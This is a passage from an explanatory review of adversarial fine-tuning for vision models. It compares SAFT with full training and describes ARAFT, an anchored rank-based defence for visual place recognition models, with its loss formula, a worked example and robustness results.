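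SAFT was worse than full training on both robustness and clean accuracy in five of the seven rows, and better on one but worse on the other in the remaining two. Its best robustness result is in the first row, but training all the weights with TRADES gave nearly the same robustness and 3.7 points more clean accuracy. So SAFT may improve the best trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy among methods that train few weights, but it doesn't improve the best trade-off overall. Wang, Ding and Wang acknowledge that its clean accuracy is below that of full training in most settings.

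This is slightly surprising if overwritten features are the main problem, since SAFT leaves over 95% of the weights unchanged. But the weights it trains have the largest gradients, and full training would probably have changed those weights most anyway. Freezing the others may therefore protect less than the percentage suggests. The practical benefit is lower memory use, 5.6 GiB instead of 6.6 GiB for ViT-B. Training took just as long because SAFT still computes every gradient before discarding most of them.

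### Anchoring a ranking

Some models rank things instead of classifying them. A visual place recognition model, for example, works out where a photograph was taken by finding the most similar image in a database of known locations. It turns each image into a descriptor, much like an embedding, and ranks the database images by how close their descriptors are to the photograph's. Recall here means the share of photographs for which the top-ranked image shows the right place.

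Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026), in *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, attacked two such models, SuperVLAD and BoQ. A budget of 1/255 was enough to reduce recall to 0.2% or less on four test sets. Their defence, ARAFT, starts from the released models, which had already learned place recognition, and minimises

L_clean + L_rank + ‖f(x′) − f₀(x)‖²

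L_clean is the original training loss on clean images. The last term is the anchor, which has the same form as FARE's loss and pulls the descriptor of the attacked photograph towards the one that the frozen original model gave the clean photograph. L_rank depends on a smooth version of the correct image's rank:

r = 1 + Σₙ σ( (d(x′, p) − d(x′, n)) / 0.05 )

In this formula d is distance, p is another image of the same place, and the sum runs over the five most similar images of other places. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose p is at distance 0.80 from the query and the five images of other places are at 0.75, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00. One of them is closer than p, so p's true rank is 2, and the formula gives r = 2.18. Unlike the true rank, r changes a little whenever a distance does, so training can follow its gradient. The loss becomes substantial once r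 passes 1.5. For p, ARAFT uses the image of the same place that is furthest from the query, because a loss based on the nearest one would vanish as soon as that image ranked safely ahead of the images of other places.

Before running any experiments, Kira and colleagues decided to accept a loss of at most 5 points of clean recall on the validation set. Every three epochs they measured robust recall, averaged over attacks at 2/255 and 4/255. ARAFT reached 47.3% robust recall on SuperVLAD with a clean loss of 4.6 points. Plain adversarial training, with the same attack and the same gradually rising perturbation budget but no anchor, had no checkpoint within the 5-point limit. With a 10-point limit, it reached only 21.7%. It overtook ARAFT at a clean loss of 14.3 points and later peaked at 56.1%.

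The anchor therefore extends the frontier where the clean loss is small, but plain training still reaches the highest robustness. The same pattern appeared on BoQ without retuning. In the test results, averaged over four datasets, the better choice also depends on the attack. Each row uses the method's most robust checkpoint.

| Model and training | Clean recall (%) | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
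|---|---|---|---|
| SuperVLAD, plain adversarial | 61.7 | 46.4 | 32.0 |
| SuperVLAD, ARAFT | 71.9 | 46.1 | 22.8 |
| BoQ, plain adversarial | 63.4 | 47.2 | 31.6 |
| BoQ, ARAFT | 74.3 | 49.8 | 26.0 |

At 2/255, ARAFT was about as robust as plain training and had at least 10 points more clean recall. At 4/255, it had the same gain in clean recall but was 6 to 9 points less robust than plain training.

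The anchor explains only part of the difference from plain training. Kira and colleagues also trained SuperVLAD with a smooth ranking loss and no anchor, using the nearest image of the same place as p. Like plain training, this run had no checkpoint within the 5-point limit, but it reached 50.8% robust recall while losing 11.1 points of clean recall, a far better trade-off than plain training. The anchor still seems necessary to keep the drop in clean recall under 5 points. Doubling its weight reduced that drop to 3.7 points but also lowered robust recall to 44.3%, so beyond a certain strength, increasing the weight mainly trades robust recall for clean recall.

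Freezing whole sections of the network worked much worse than anchoring it. In short trial runs, freezing four or eight of the transformer blocks gave robust recall of at most 0.15% within the 5-point limit, compared with 35.4% when every block could change. SAFT also freezes most weights, but it selects them individually, which may be why it keeps most of the robustness of full training.

The 5-point limit also applied only to the validation images. On the test sets, ARAFT lost about 2 points of clean recall on photographs of Pittsburgh but 17 to 24 points on two sets with large changes of season or lighting. Ordinary fine-tuning without attacks accounted for some of this loss, lowering SuperVLAD's recall by 6.5 points on one of the two sets. The anchor needs no labels, so Kira and colleagues suggest applying it to unlabelled images from the place where the system will run, but they have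 not yet tried this.
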